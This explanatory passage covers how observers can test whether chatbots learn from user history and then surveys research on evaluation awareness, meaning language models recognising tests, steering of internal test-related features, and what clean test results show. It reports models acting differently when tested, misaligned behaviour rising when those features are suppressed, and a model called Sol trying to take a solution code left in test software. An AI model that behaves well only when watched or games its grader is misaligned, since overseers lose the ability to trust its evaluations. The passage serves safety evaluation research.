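An observer who monitors one account over time cannot tell the effect of stored memory from that of an update, because the user's history and the provider's software may change in the same week. To separate the two, the observer can create several new accounts on the same day with the same settings and randomly assign each one a history. In half the accounts, the observer mentions being a vegetarian, and in the other half, something unrelated to food, at the same length. A week later, the observer asks for a dinner recipe in a new conversation on every account at about the same time.

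An update would affect both groups alike. Suppose each group has ten accounts, and nine in the first group and three in the second receive a meatless recipe. If the history made no difference, a random division would put at least nine of the twelve meatless recipes in the first group about one time in 100, so the history is very probably the cause. Facchini's design also changes only one thing, the founder, but the founder's details are in the prompt, so it measures a response to the present input and not to the past.

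The number of accounts matters more than the number of questions. A hundred requests from one account show its behaviour precisely, but that account may differ from the others for an unrelated reason, such as a trial feature that the provider gave to some users. Each request may also add to the account's memory. Asking the main question once per account, or preventing the system from saving new notes during the test, avoids that problem.

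If the groups differ, the observer can delete the stored notes in half of the accounts from each group and ask again. If the difference disappears in those accounts, it came from the notes, but if it remains, that suggests the provider keeps other information about the user. In either case, experience changed the response. Whether the response improved depends on the standard, since a vegetarian may want a chicken recipe when she is cooking for guests.

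Comparing matched accounts would miss learning that reaches the shared weights, because it would affect both groups. To detect it, an observer could invent 20 words with definitions, pick ten at random, and use those ten in many conversations without publishing any of the 20 elsewhere. If new accounts later define these ten correctly more often than the other ten, users' conversations have probably reached the training data. A negative result would be less informative, since the observer's conversations may have little effect among millions.

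### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a system responds to a test as it would to ordinary use. Language models can often tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts with tools.

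Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation served a real need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that suggested it was a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family had the highest AUC.

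The method affects these figures. Questions that work well for one model can perform near chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose them separately for each model. They also found that every model judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. If most of the real conversations in a collection came from one company's models, that could raise or lower the scores for reasons unrelated to testing. A model that answers correctly when asked whether a conversation is a test might also never consider the question unprompted.

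Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for signs that a model recognises a test without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of its runs on some tests for deceptive behaviour. They also cite the developer Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic did not report full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model had often mentioned being tested and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

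OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is supposed to be in. It warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

Developers can look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so, because they have access to its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that internal signs of possible recognition appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% had clear internal signs but no mention in the text, 0.8% had only a mention, and 0.3% had both. An observer who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns that had a clear internal sign, a mention, or both.

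The trend continued in 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Tests and real use also appeared largely distinguishable in the model's internal activity. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Altering the internal signal

Like the untrained networks in the coin game, a model may contain information that it does not use. Researchers who want to know whether recognition affects behaviour therefore have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

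*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies the usual method to six models with published weights. The researchers first compare a model's activity during tests with its activity during ordinary conversations to find the direction in which the two differ. They then add or subtract some of that direction while the model is working. Because the prompt stays the same, any change in the answers must come from the intervention.

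In a similar study before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified internal features that were related to tests and had become more active during training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppressing these features made the model mention tests less often. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, mentions fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the intervention, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of the model's good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on the features.

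Recognition is the natural explanation, but not the only one. One of the suppressed features responded to fake or suspicious content in general, and a model that is less sensitive to such content may behave worse for that reason alone. The intervention could also have disrupted the model's other computations. Testing equally large changes in random directions would help to rule out this second possibility.

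The intervention does not always have an effect in other models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish tests from real use based on the internal states of 35 models, most clearly just before the middle layer. Yet adding the corresponding direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models tested. The paper argues that the change has to be stronger and spread over several layers. It is also possible that the difference is represented in these models but has little effect on their behaviour.

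### What good behaviour in a test supports

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may still follow one fixed policy. Its test results are hard for an observer to interpret because the tests no longer resemble the inputs it receives in ordinary use.

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a failure. If the runs are a fair sample of ordinary use, the observer can be 95% confident that the model fails in less than about 1% of ordinary use. But suppose the model recognised 240 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in them regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 60 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 5%. If the model recognised all 300, the runs put no upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

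This calculation assumes the worst case for the runs the model recognised. If recognition does not affect behaviour, all 300 runs count in full, and Anthropic's finding of modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that many of them should. Recognition can also make behaviour worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. An outside observer knows neither how many runs the model recognised nor how recognition affected its behaviour, so the range of possible failure rates in use stays wide.

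The same problem arose with a test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the model difficult hacking problems and left a second solution code in the surrounding test software, where a model could take it instead of solving the problem. An earlier model, Sol, tried to take the code in most runs, and Astra never did. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The result still shows that the two models behaved differently in that test, but it is weaker evidence of what Astra would do in a company's network with no sign of a grader. Astra may also have recognised the test in some runs where it wrote nothing about grading. OpenAI cautioned, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.
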